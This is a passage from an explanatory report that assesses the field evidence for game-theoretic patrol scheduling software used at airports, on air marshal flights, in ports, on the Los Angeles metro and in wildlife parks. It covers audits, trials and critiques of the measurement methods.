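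Against these experts, the SUQR schedule earned more than the standard one in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly more in 19. Its weights had been estimated from online workers, so they were still useful for a very different group. The experiment shows that a background in intelligence does not remove the errors, but the experts were playing the same short game for points, so it did not test the effects of higher stakes and months of preparation.

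Most volunteers saw the exact coverage of every target, and all of them knew what each target was worth to them because the experimenters had assigned the values. A terrorist has to estimate both, so his choices will probably look more erratic than a volunteer's.

An attacker who always chooses his best target may also appear to make mistakes if the agency has misjudged what he wants. A quantal response model with a moderate λ partly allows for this, which is a reason to use one even against attackers who plan carefully. It doesn't help if the agency has misjudged all the targets in the same direction.

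Real attackers also adapt after successes and failures, and *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticizes earlier models for ignoring this. This matters most for people who offend often, such as fare evaders and poachers, whose behaviour in the field has also been easier to compare with the models. Few terrorists attack often enough to learn this way.

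The laboratory evidence therefore gives an agency little reason to adopt any particular λ or set of weights, but a stronger reason to distrust a schedule that works only if the attacker chooses exactly as predicted. When the game is not zero-sum, a limit like the one in MATCH reduces this risk, and the agency can calculate beforehand how much it would give up. In the two-target game with β = 1, the defender gives up 0.77 if the attacker would have gone to target 2 anyway and gains 0.36 if he goes to target 1.

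## What did the airport, air marshal and port deployments measure?

The published evaluations give fairly good evidence that ARMOR and PROTECT made patrols less predictable and satisfied officials, but almost no evidence about terrorists. The developers tested schedules on simulated attackers, asked security officials for their opinions and, in Boston, used a Coast Guard team that played attackers. The only real offenders in the records are people caught with drugs or guns at airport checkpoints and people whom boat crews reported in the harbour, and the records do not show that any of them had studied the patrols.

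### Why a quiet decade proves little

The obvious test is whether attacks became rarer. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack per decade on average if its patrols had no effect, and that attacks happen independently. The chance of a decade without any attack is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. The table compares this with the chance when patrols work. The last column gives the updated probabilities for someone who thought the three possibilities equally likely and then saw ten years without an attack.

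| What the patrols do | Expected attacks per decade | Chance of no attack in a decade | Probability after a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 37% | 20% |
| Prevent half of all attacks | 0.5 | 61% | 32% |
| Prevent nine in ten | 0.1 | 90% | 48% |

Ten years without an attack are a reason for some optimism, but there is still a one in five chance that the patrols do nothing. If patrols halved the attack rate, even an agency that knew the old rate exactly would need about 200 years of records to have a four in five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Cockpit doors, passenger screening and the number of people who want to attack airports would all change long before then.

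The number of foiled attacks doesn't show how effective a patrol is, because a patrol that deterred every attacker would never catch one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out that nobody knows how many weapons have passed ARMOR's checkpoints unnoticed. They also consider it generally impossible to measure deterrence directly, since an agency would have to know how many attacks were never attempted because of its patrols.

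### Why the developers did not run a controlled trial

Jain and colleagues noted that a trial at the airport would require the police to alternate between the old and new scheduling methods for six months to a year, while passenger numbers, the economy, world politics and the number of attackers all stayed the same. A trial would also face a difficulty peculiar to security games, because attackers respond to the patrols they have watched over some period. An attacker who watched during a switch would respond to a mixture of the two schedules, which the police would never use in normal operation. Taylor and colleagues add that turning a security system on and off is impractical and may be unethical.

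The hardest problem to avoid at a single airport seems to be attackers watching during a switch between methods. A trial doesn't need constant conditions if it assigns the methods at random over enough periods, because outside changes are then spread across both methods. The ethical objection is strongest once an agency knows that the new system works better, but the purpose of a trial would be to find that out.

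An agency with many sites could have avoided the switching problem by randomly choosing which sites got the software first. The Coast Guard introduced PROTECT port by port, so it may have been able to do this. Attacks would still have been too rare to use as a measure, but the Coast Guard could have compared, for example, how well a trained observer predicted the next patrol at ports with and without the software.

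Taylor and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness, and using them in a cost-benefit analysis.

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic calculation | Expected losses under different schedules | Depends on the model of the attacker |
| Laboratory game | How people choose targets | The players are not real attackers |
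| Records of foiled attacks | Attacks stopped | The number of attempts is unknown |
| Red team (staff who probe the defences as attackers would) | Weaknesses in the real defences | Costly, possibly dangerous and hard to repeat |
| Expert review | Most aspects of security, including hidden measures | Experts disagree and rarely give numbers |

They rate game-theoretic calculation high on accuracy and red teams low. These ratings make sense only if "accuracy" mainly means precision and repeatability. A calculation gives the same answer every time, but that answer may be wrong about how real attackers behave.

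Security agencies are used to relying on expert opinion. Taylor and colleagues cite a multi-year Federal Aviation Administration project that compared seven ways of assessing airport security. The method that ranked first averaged experts' qualitative ratings.

### ARMOR: better schedules and more arrests

The clearest evidence about ARMOR concerns the schedule. Before ARMOR, according to Taylor and colleagues, the Los Angeles police repeated a fixed sequence of checkpoints and never used the same one on consecutive days. Each checkpoint stayed in place all day, so anyone who had recorded the sequence could often tell which roads would be clear on a given date. With ARMOR, the police moved checkpoints during the day and no longer followed a sequence. This was an improvement under almost any theory of how attackers behave, although a simple lottery would also have removed the pattern.

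The case for using ARMOR instead of a simple lottery relies on simulated attackers. Jain and colleagues used ARMOR's payoffs for dog patrols to calculate the defender's expected payoff in four games.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for every terminal | 6 | −1.47 |
| Game-theoretic | 3 | 1.11 |
| Game-theoretic | 5 | 3.38 |
| Game-theoretic | 6 | 4.41 |

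Against a simulated attacker, three well-placed teams did better than six placed with equal odds. With six teams and eight terminals, equal odds protect every terminal 75 percent of the time, including those a terrorist would hardly consider. The attacker chooses the terminal where the 25 percent chance of finding no team is worth most to him.

However, this attacker is the one the game-theoretic schedule was designed to resist, so with equal numbers of dogs, that schedule could not have done worse than one that gave each terminal equal odds. The size of its advantage is informative only if the experts estimated the payoffs well and real attackers choose as the model assumes. Equal odds are also easy to beat, and a lottery weighted by each terminal's value would have been a harder test.

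Taylor and colleagues checked two of the model's assumptions. They first varied how the attacker breaks ties, running 161 trials for each number of dog teams. It made little difference whether he chose the tied terminal that was best for the police, the one that was worst, or one at random. In the two-target game from earlier sections, the defender loses most of her payoff under the same change. The airport's payoffs may be closer to zero-sum, in which case targets that are tied for the attacker are nearly tied for the police too.

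They then multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The checkpoint schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is reassuring, but the theory predicts roughly this result, because the best odds depend mainly on the attacker's payoffs. Changing those payoffs would have been a harder test, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in payoffs can change the best schedule a lot.

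The records of real offenders are harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues compared violations at checkpoints between 17 April 2006 and 31 July 2007, before ARMOR, with those in 2008. Drug offences rose from 4 in just over 15 months to 30 in 12 months, so the monthly rate increased almost tenfold. But the police ran only one checkpoint a day before ARMOR, and a larger budget later let them run several. If they ran, say, three times as many in 2008, the rate per checkpoint would have risen only about threefold. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing many conclusions from these figures.

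Even with equal numbers of checkpoints, the comparison would be ambiguous. An unpredictable schedule catches more offenders if they can no longer avoid the checkpoints, but fewer if it scares them away. Most people with drugs in the car were probably just travelling to the airport and had never thought about where the checkpoints would be.

In January 2009, police found firearms at seven stops. One vehicle contained 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues write that the police appear to be catching potential attackers at a high rate, but there is no evidence in the records that any of these people intended an attack. ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by then, or about 16,000 a month. If January's total was close to that average, police found firearms in roughly one vehicle in 2,300 that month. Without the same rate for the old checkpoints,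 we can't tell whether the new schedule helped.

Taylor and colleagues suggest it would be better to compare arrests at checkpoints with arrests resulting from the airport's other security measures. If only the checkpoint arrests had risen after August 2007, a general increase in crime or policing would be a less likely explanation for the rise. The police considered these statistics too sensitive to share with researchers.

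The remaining evidence comes from officials. The director of the airport police said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and an assistant chief told a congressional committee that the airport had become safer partly because of it. Israeli transport security experts who reviewed the airport called ARMOR a key part of its defences. Their review is more independent than the statements by the police, who had chosen the system. The experts would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, but we cannot infer from their approval how much ARMOR reduced the risk.

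### IRIS and GUARDS: evaluations behind closed doors

The air marshal service did its own evaluation of IRIS, decided that it met the service's requirements and began a pilot. The service refused to disclose any details, according to Jain and colleagues. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it tested the schedules, asked schedulers what they thought or tried to predict how attackers would respond.

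The developers' own test used simulated attackers. Jain and colleagues combined the week of real flights mentioned earlier with invented payoffs and home cities for the marshals. A schedule with equal odds gave the defender a payoff 19 percent lower than the game-theoretic schedule did.

That percentage is a poor measure of the size of the benefit, because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. Suppose the two schedules earn 10 and 8.1, a difference of 19 percent. Adding 90 to all the defender's payoffs changes no decisions, but the schedules now earn 100 and 98.1, a difference of less than 2 percent. The test shows which schedule does better against the modelled attacker, but not by how much in lives or money.

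More useful evidence about the old schedules comes from outside the project. *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes excerpts from a classified evaluation of the air marshals. The Homeland Security Institute, a federally funded research centre, had completed the evaluation in 2006. The institute found the service's overall approach reasonable, but in a month of flight assignments it found that marshals covered certain types of flight less often than others. It warned that even if average coverage was good, marshals might often fly some flights and rarely or never fly comparable ones.

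The institute recommended choosing a coverage rate for each group of similar flights according to risk, and then selecting individual flights at random. It reasoned that terrorists might learn a group's average rate through long surveillance but would never know for certain whether a particular flight had marshals that day. IRIS, which went into use three years later, makes almost the same assumption, that the attacker knows the probability of coverage but not which flights are covered. The institute's argument supports the design of IRIS, but it isn't evidence of what any terrorists actually learned.

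At the time of GAO's audit, the service planned domestic assignments with modified airline software and international ones by hand. The service used IRIS for the international flights, where it probably had more room to improve on existing practice.

Even less is public about the trial of GUARDS. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, mentions the trial but gives no results, so GUARDS cannot count as evidence that the approach works in the field.

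### PROTECT: several changes at once

The Coast Guard allowed more of its evaluation to be published. Shieh and colleagues, five of whom worked for the Coast Guard, plotted how often boats visited each patrol area in Boston on each day of the week. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on one day and were rare on another, and a valuable area might get more visits than a less valuable one on some days and fewer on others. With PROTECT, no day had so few visits, and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits.

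Any program that used the same odds every day should produce this result. The graphs are still informative because they show the patrols crews carried out, not just those the software scheduled. They suggest that the crews largely kept to the schedule, as the model requires. But the Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas into fewer, larger ones in the meantime, so the graphs do not compare the same places. Shieh and colleagues also blurred the numbers of visits for security reasons.

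The evidence about deterrence comes from people who played the role of attackers. The Coast Guard set up an Adversarial Perspective Team to think like individuals with ties to al-Qaeda or its affiliates, considering their aims, skills, resources and culture. The team assessed the port before and after PROTECT and judged that the patrols had become a stronger deterrent, but Shieh and colleagues do not say by how much.

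The team was not neutral, because it was assessing changes that it had partly made itself. It gave boat crews new guidance on how to conduct patrols, and its advice helped persuade the designers to drop the assumption of a fully rational attacker. As far as the published account shows, its members also knew which patrols were the new ones, so they may have expected an improvement.

The evidence about real offenders has the same weakness. There were no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT, but crews began to report some afterwards. Businesses in the port said the Coast Guard seemed "to be everywhere, all the time", although it had no additional boats or crews. Shieh and colleagues attribute the improvement jointly to PROTECT and the new guidance.

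The guidance alone could explain the rise in reports if it taught crews what to look for or encouraged them to write it down. Crews in a busy harbour had filed no earlier reports, which is more likely due to how they kept records than to a lack of crime. To separate the effect of the guidance from that of the new patrol schedules, the Coast Guard could have given the same guidance to crews in another port that still planned its patrols by hand.

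### What the auditors found

In later audits, GAO examined whether the air marshal service could show that it was using its marshals well. The 2009 report listed the service's measures of success, which included marksmanship scores, public confidence, the share of its coverage targets it met, and the number of successful attacks on flights with marshals. The annual target for attacks was zero, and the service had met it since September 2001.

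This official performance measure has the rare-event problem, and it also counts only attacks on flights with marshals aboard. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants to abolish the programme, marshals are on little more than 5 percent of flights. If that is right, about 19 out of 20 attacks on randomly chosen flights would not count. If attackers knew which flights had marshals and avoided them, no attack would count, so the service would get a perfect score even with a completely predictable roster.

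The measure based on coverage targets had problems too. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) explains that the service combined its results for ten categories of flight into one score. It capped each result at 100 percent of the target, then took the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares), which gives high results more weight than low ones. If nine categories met their targets and the tenth had no marshals, the score would be about 95 percent, and the service considered anything above 90 percent good.

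The score fell below 90 percent in only one month between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. But 74 of the 598 monthly results for individual categories did not exceed 90 percent, and one category was at or below that level about two thirds of the time. The score also doesn't measure whether an outsider could predict which flights had marshals.

GAO found that the air marshal service made important decisions before software was used to draw up a schedule. The service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights according to its travel budget and staff numbers, without considering risk. It chose which regions to focus on within the United States by consulting 30 experts, without a formal risk assessment. Officials met every quarter to decide what share of international flights to cover for each country and airport, but they did not record their reasons.

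IRIS then randomized the international assignments. Officials, rather than the game, therefore seem to have decided how marshals were divided among destinations. IRIS could still make it hard to guess which flight to a given city had marshals, but its probabilities would be optimal only within limits that were not derived from the model. The published simulations may overstate what IRIS achieved in use, because in them the game was used to distribute marshals over a whole region.

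GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that the TSA had data on how well passenger screening, baggage screening and explosives dogs worked, but none for its air marshal service, which cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. The District Sentinel's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* (2017) reports that officials cited the lack of a major attack on an American airliner as proof that their security measures worked.

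GAO recommended that the TSA find ways to assess deterrence. In response, the TSA commissioned several studies, including one on how attackers change their plans when they notice security measures. In *Federal Air Marshal Service*, Sherman (2024) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the TSA had used the results in its decisions, and GAO considers the recommendation fulfilled. Her testimony does not include the results, so it does not show whether air marshals deter attackers.

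GAO also closed its recommendation to consider risk when dividing marshals between domestic and international flights, but for a different reason. In March 2018, the service stopped setting annual targets for the two groups, so the recommendation no longer applied.

### Are the systems still in use?

Published accounts describe ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT as deployed up to 2018, but public sources do not show whether the agencies still use them in 2026. In May 2016, GAO reported that air marshals were using IRIS for international flights. In June 2016, Tambe said all the applications were still in use, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*. PROTECT was then running in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, and ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a company run by Tambe's former students.

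An agency can replace such software without telling the public. The air marshal service changed how it assigns marshals in 2018 and told GAO in November 2020 that it planned further changes. Even if the service still runs IRIS, the program may now have a different role.

In 2016, the service also expected to have a tool within seven to ten years to score the risk of every domestic flight. Those scores could supply some of the payoffs for a security game covering domestic flights, but they would not by themselves show what an attacker wants.

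In September 2024, Sherman reported that the air marshal service still put armed marshals on selected domestic and international flights and also assigned some to security work on the ground. Its budget had fallen from a peak of $966 million in fiscal year 2012 to $735 million in 2023.

The service assigns some marshals outside the random schedule, giving priority to flights on which a known or suspected terrorist has a ticket. HSToday's *GAO*, an article on one of the workforce audits, reports that marshals typically get between one and 72 hours' notice. Requests for these missions rose significantly between 2010 and 2014. The missions make sense when the intelligence is good, but each one may take marshals away from a flight in the random schedule. As with the Coast Guard's distress calls, the service would have to base its odds on the flights that marshals actually take.

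Between 2019 and 2023, the TSA also sent marshals to the border with Mexico, in groups of more than 200, for duties such as escorting detainees. FEDweek's *IG Questions Value of Deploying Air Marshals for Border Service* describes a review of these deployments by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The TSA had never set measurable goals for the marshals' everyday work, so it could not tell how much their absence had affected flight security.

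## What do fare evaders, poachers and other frequent offenders do in the field?

Fare evaders, poachers and thieves offend often enough to leave records of their behavior, while terrorists attack too rarely to leave comparable ones. These records contradict several assumptions of the standard model. Officers often can't complete a planned patrol, offenders seem to respond to recent patrols as well as the long-run odds of meeting one, and some of them look for officers before they act. Researchers can now predict fairly well where rangers will find snares, but they have much weaker evidence that patrols reduce poaching.

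### Patrols that missed their trains

When the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department began testing TRUSTS, the city's metro stations had no ticket barriers. Officers checked tickets on trains and at station exits, and passengers without a ticket risked a fine. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that 6 percent of riders had no ticket and that evasion cost $5.6 million a year.

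Their game has one leader and a very large number of followers, each representing the riders who make the same trip at the same time every day. Yin and colleagues assume that these riders know exactly how likely an inspection is and choose whatever costs them less on average. With a ticket price of $1.50 and a fine of, say, $100, all of them would buy tickets if the chance of inspection were above 1.5 percent, and none would if it were below. The game is zero-sum because the department wants to collect as much money as possible from tickets and fines, and riders want to pay as little as possible.

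A patrol is a path through the timetable. An officer might ride from one station to the next, check tickets at the exit for a while and then catch a particular train back. TRUSTS favours patrols with few changes, since complicated ones are easy to get wrong.

Events interrupted the officers in four of the first five trials on the metro. An officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train on her schedule, which made the rest of her instructions useless. These interruptions violated the standard model's assumption that the defender carries out the patrol she has drawn.

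*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed list of trains with a plan that gives the probability of each possible next step from every station at every time. The plan runs on a smartphone, so a delayed officer can request a new schedule from wherever she is.

In a simulation of six patrol teams on the Red Line, the probability of a ten-minute delay was raised from zero to 5 percent. When officers abandoned their schedules after a delay, the share of riders who evaded the fare rose from 11 to 74 percent. With the new plan, it hardly changed. The jump is so large partly because the simulated riders are perfectly rational. Under the best schedule, officers inspect a trip no more often than is needed to make a ticket worth buying, so a few missed inspections can lead everyone on that trip to evade the fare.

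### A 21-day trial on the Blue Line

In the summer of 2013, Delle Fave and colleagues tested their schedules on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. A team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays. They used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules in which every possible next step was equally likely on the other ten, without knowing which type they had. On any day, they could ask for a new schedule if they had been delayed or thought another place would be more productive.

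| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game-theoretic schedule | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| All evaders caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedules caught about 60 percent more evaders, but the last row shows that this was almost entirely because they sent officers where there were more passengers. Evaders did not make up a larger share of the passengers there. A schedule that always sent officers to the busiest stations might have done just as well for three weeks. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that riders would eventually learn such a schedule.

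The trial was too short to test that argument. With one team patrolling for two hours a day, riders had little chance to learn how likely they were to be checked, so the trial compared two ways of finding evaders who had not adapted. It also counted the evaders caught, although TRUSTS is meant to deter evasion.

The researchers found the differences statistically significant, but they treated each half hour of patrol as a separate observation. Half hours on the same day have the same officers and a similar crowd, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

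The officers did not always follow their schedules, which bears on the models' assumption of commitment. On eight of the ten days with equal-odds schedules, they left their assigned location for another. They never did this with the game-theoretic schedules, perhaps because those kept them busy. That would be a problem for a patrol meant to deter, because an officer whose presence makes everyone at a station pay has little to do and will probably want to leave.

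About one in six passengers was caught without a valid ticket, which is also hard to reconcile with the modelled rider. In the model, that share is possible only if everyone evades on some trips and nobody does on others. More likely, riders who faced the same risk made different choices, since some people misjudge the risk and others pay regardless of it. The published averages don't separate individual trips, so they can't show which explanation is right.

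The same research group tried a separate counter-terrorism schedule on the metro, in an exercise where 80 officers in 23 teams protected ten stations (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014, *Security Games in the Field*). In the first half, the teams followed schedules drawn up by people, and in the second, they followed schedules drawn up by software. Observers at the stations rated security on 12 statements and gave the software schedules higher ratings on all but one. Nobody played an attacker, though, and the teams had several hours of practice before the second half began.

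### Thieves who look first

A phone thief can leave a station if he sees an officer and go somewhere else, so he doesn't have to choose a station weeks in advance. An and Tambe treat this kind of offense as a separate class, opportunistic crime, in which offenders plan little, observe patrols only briefly and change their minds as chances arise.

A thief who moves on when he sees an officer does not fit the assumption that the attacker picks his target before he can see the day's patrol. If he steals at the next station instead, the officer has made him travel a little further but has not prevented a theft. To reduce theft, the police also have to make moving on unattractive.

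On a Los Angeles line with 14 stations, two stations had particularly many crimes. The scheduling software gave high coverage to both and to their neighbours, because its model predicted that thieves would avoid the obvious places. In a two-day field trial, two teams of two officers patrolled for two hours a day, and they wrote five citations and made two arrests. Delle Fave and colleagues take this as support for the model, but they did not compare the schedule with any other or measure crime before and after, so the trial shows only that officers could follow the schedule.

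In the laboratory study of simulated street crime mentioned earlier, players who had just succeeded at a station were more likely to try it again than players who had found an officer there. Criminologists call this pattern repeat victimization. A station's risk therefore depends on its recent history, even when the odds of a patrol there stay the same.

### Snares that rangers never find

The largest body of field data comes from wildlife parks, where poachers set wire snares and return later to check them. A snare can cost as little as 50 cents and takes little skill to make, according to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018).

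Poachers and rangers seldom meet. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, counted 89,491 observations by rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park between 2010 and 2016. Of these, 2,063 concerned poaching, and rangers saw a poacher in only 111. Because the victims are animals, no one reports the snares that rangers miss. The paper cites an estimate that rangers remove about 10 percent of snares.

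A park's records show where rangers found snares, which depends on where they looked and how hard. Suppose poachers are active in 20 percent of the map squares in both the north and south of a park. Rangers search the north thoroughly and find signs of poaching in 40 percent of the affected squares. They pass through the south quickly and find signs in 10 percent. The records will show poaching in 8 percent of northern squares and 2 percent of southern ones, so the north will appear to have four times as much poaching. If the park then sends more patrols north, the next set of records will make the difference look even larger.

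PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) was designed to plan patrols from records like these. It estimates the risk of poaching in each square kilometre, then searches for good patrol routes. The first version, from 2014, modelled poachers with SUQR, the model from the laboratory games, in which an attacker weighs coverage, reward and penalty separately.

Its successors dealt with missed snares in different ways. CAPTURE, from 2016, has one layer that estimates where poachers are active and another that estimates whether rangers will notice. INTERCEPT, from 2017, assumes that rangers find every snare. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, which sort places by a series of yes-or-no questions about, for example, the distance to a road. INTERCEPT ran faster and predicted better than CAPTURE, even though its assumption was false. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong,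 Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes CAPTURE's poor performance to its complexity.

A later method, iWare-E, treats a find as certain evidence of poaching, but counts the absence of a find as evidence of no poaching only if rangers searched enough. It trains several models and combines their predictions. Each model's training data leaves out records of no finds from places where rangers walked less than a certain distance.

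### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In the first field test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth park spent a month patrolling places selected using INTERCEPT. They found more poaching than in an average month, but the test had no control group. A second test lasted five months and compared places with high and low predicted risk, but only 9 percent of the tested area was classed as high-risk.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose places that rangers had rarely visited, so that the software could not succeed by repeating old patrol habits, and they did not tell rangers which places the software had rated as risky. The table shows in how many of the patrolled one-kilometre squares rangers found signs of poaching.

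| Park and period | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The predicted order of risk was right in all four tests. But in Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres per square in the high-risk places and 2 to 2.5 in the others. Over both periods, they found poaching in 8.6 squares per 100 kilometres walked in high-risk places, 10.4 in medium-risk places and 5.2 in low-risk ones. Counting by distance understates poaching in the high-risk places, because a square counts once however many snares it contains. Still, some of the predictions' apparent success in Uganda may reflect longer searches.

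Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers' intuition led them to spend more time in the risky places. If so, the software's assessment of risk matched theirs, which is reassuring but makes it less clear how much the software adds.

The first Cambodian test is more convincing because rangers covered similar distances in all three groups, 84 to 111 kilometres, and their finds differed by more than the distances did. They also removed more than a thousand snares in a month, compared with the usual two or three hundred, but as in the first Ugandan test, something other than the software may have changed. For example, the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016.

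These tests evaluated the predictions, not the patrol routes. Xu and colleagues also report that their planning method increases snare detection by 30 percent on average, but they calculated that figure by comparing routes that allow for uncertainty with routes that ignore it. They scored both with a formula that penalizes uncertainty.

The most recent poacher models use the methods behind AI image generators. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model to represent the range of things poachers might do, then looks for patrols that work well across that range. Kong and colleagues point out that this approach does not allow for missed snares. Their own model, WILDFLOW, allows for them, and they tested it on past records from the two Ugandan parks. Their score, which is 1 for a perfect model, combines the share of predicted finds that were real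 and the share of real finds that the model predicted.

| Model | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model (logistic regression) | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Best of the other models | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| WILDFLOW | 0.411 | 0.205 |

WILDFLOW's gain over the best rival is 7 percent in one park and 10 percent in the other. Removing the part of WILDFLOW that allows for missed snares lowered its average score in Murchison Falls by 28 percent, from 0.411 to 0.297. So missed snares do seem to matter, as CAPTURE's design assumed, even though CAPTURE did worse than a model that ignored them.

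WILDFLOW had no field results when Kong and colleagues published it in August 2025. They planned trials at Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park, with similar patrol effort in every risk group and snares counted per kilometre walked. This design would fix the main weakness of the earlier Ugandan tests.

### When offenders come back every month

The standard game ends after a terrorist attack, but a poacher who loses a snare can set another the next week. An and Tambe describe poaching and illegal fishing as repeated games in which many offenders are active at once. The agency sets the probability of patrolling each area, collects reports for perhaps a month and then sets new probabilities.

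This changes what the agency should do, because offenders may respond to past patrols rather than current ones. Some models reviewed by Xu and colleagues assume that poachers respond to an average of recent patrols. As an extreme case, suppose that attackers in the two-target game from earlier sections respond only to last month's patrols. The defender could alternate between guarding target 1 for a month and target 2 for a month. Each month, the attackers would go to the target she had left unguarded the month before and find her there. She would get 5 and 10 in alternate months, or 7.5 on average, compared with at most 2.27 from fixed odds.

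Attackers who noticed the pattern would do the opposite, and her average would fall to −5. Fixed odds are therefore safer against offenders who learn quickly, and the agency can gain by changing them only if it has good evidence of how slowly offenders respond.

*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* introduces SHARP, a model that also accounts for the offender's own experience. Success at one target makes similar targets more attractive to him, and failure makes them less attractive. A poacher who loses his snares beside one river may therefore avoid other riverbanks, even unpatrolled ones.

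The paper's second point is that poachers who have only faced light patrols reveal little about how they would respond to heavy ones, and that recording thousands more of their choices would not help. SHARP fills this gap by assuming that people treat unfamiliar targets much like similar ones they have already tried. It also allows for how people misjudge probabilities. The evidence for SHARP comes from repeated games with human players, so the model still needs support from park records.

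Patrols in a repeated game also have to gather information. Suppose rangers know that one valley yields ten snares a month. They have never searched a second valley, which is equally likely to yield two a month or sixteen. Its expected yield is nine, so a planner who considers only the next month will never send anyone there. Patrolling only the first valley yields 120 snares over a year, but if the rangers try the second valley for one month and then patrol whichever is better, they can expect 152.

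The planning method that Xu and colleagues proposed instead steers patrols away from places where the prediction is uncertain. It does so because rangers aim to remove as many snares as possible and therefore favour patrols that are more certain to find some. Planners can also use the researchers' calculations to see where more data would change the routes most, so a park could set aside a few patrols to explore those places.

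Rangers' knowledge soon goes out of date. Kong and colleagues train their model on only the previous three years of records, even though some parks have 20 years of them, because staffing, land use and the prices of illegal products keep changing.

Illegal fishing raises similar problems, since high profits and a low chance of seizure encourage people to keep offending. Route Fifty reports that Tambe's group adapted its Coast Guard software to search for illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. The program ignored the weather, although fishing boats are likely to stay in port during storms. This can waste patrols and mislead planners, who may credit earlier patrols for an empty sea when a storm kept the boats away. Sinha and colleagues mention that the Coast Guard tested a fisheries program called MIDAS, but neither source reports how often boats reoffended or whether patrols reduced illegal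 fishing.

### Do patrols deter poachers or move them?

If rangers remove only a tenth of the snares and rarely catch anyone, most of a patrol's benefit has to come from deterrence. Counting snares can't show whether patrols deter poachers, because the number found depends on how hard rangers search, where they look and how well poachers have learned to hide their snares, as well as on how much poaching there is.

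Earlier studies mostly failed to find clear evidence that patrols deter poaching. According to Xu and colleagues, one study of four protected areas found that more patrolling was followed by less snaring in only one of them, and the link there was weak. Two studies of smaller areas suggested deterrence but did not properly account for how hard rangers were searching at the time.

A 2020 study used records from two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. It estimated the odds of finding poaching in each square kilometre based on how attractive the place was to poachers, how much rangers were patrolling it, and how much they had patrolled it in the previous period. More patrolling in the previous period went with lower odds of finding poaching in both parks, whatever the length of the period, from a month to a year. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much patrolling varies, went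 with odds that were 4 to 26 percent lower.

The study gives no margins of error, and the direction of the deterrent effect is more credible than its size. The same increase in current patrolling multiplied the odds of a find by between two and nine, so a small mistake in correcting for current effort could hide a deterrent effect or create a false one. In the year-by-year comparison, the two parks' estimates for past and current effort also match to three decimal places. This is surprising because Murchison Falls has about three times the other park's share of positive records, and the match may come from how the researchers fitted the model.

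Xu and colleagues also expected poachers to respond more to losing snares than to patrols they never see. In six of eight comparisons, past finds did have a larger effect than past patrolling. Some of the effect of past finds could be a statistical artefact. Suppose rangers find snares in a square in two years out of seven, purely by chance. After a year with a find, only one of the other six years has a find, so the chance of a find in the next year is 1/6. After a year without one, it is 1/3. If a model estimates each square's usual level from the same seven years, this difference may look like deterrence in its results, and the error is larger when there are fewer periods. The estimated effect was indeed largest in the year-by-year comparison.

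The evidence for displacement is weaker. Rangers were more likely to find poaching in a square if they had found more of it in the surrounding squares in the previous period. Xu and colleagues conclude that patrols push poachers into neighbouring areas. But they measured past finds nearby, not past patrolling, and those finds may only mean that poachers are active in the whole area. A park could test for displacement by increasing patrols in randomly chosen places, then searching equally hard around the places with and without extra patrols.

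Later research offers some support for displacement. Kong and colleagues cite several studies in which stronger patrols reduced poaching in one place and raised the risk nearby. WILDFLOW also outperformed the simple statistical model most where rangers had patrolled the neighbouring squares heavily. Poachers moving to avoid rangers could explain this, but these places also tended to be near patrol posts, where the records are better.

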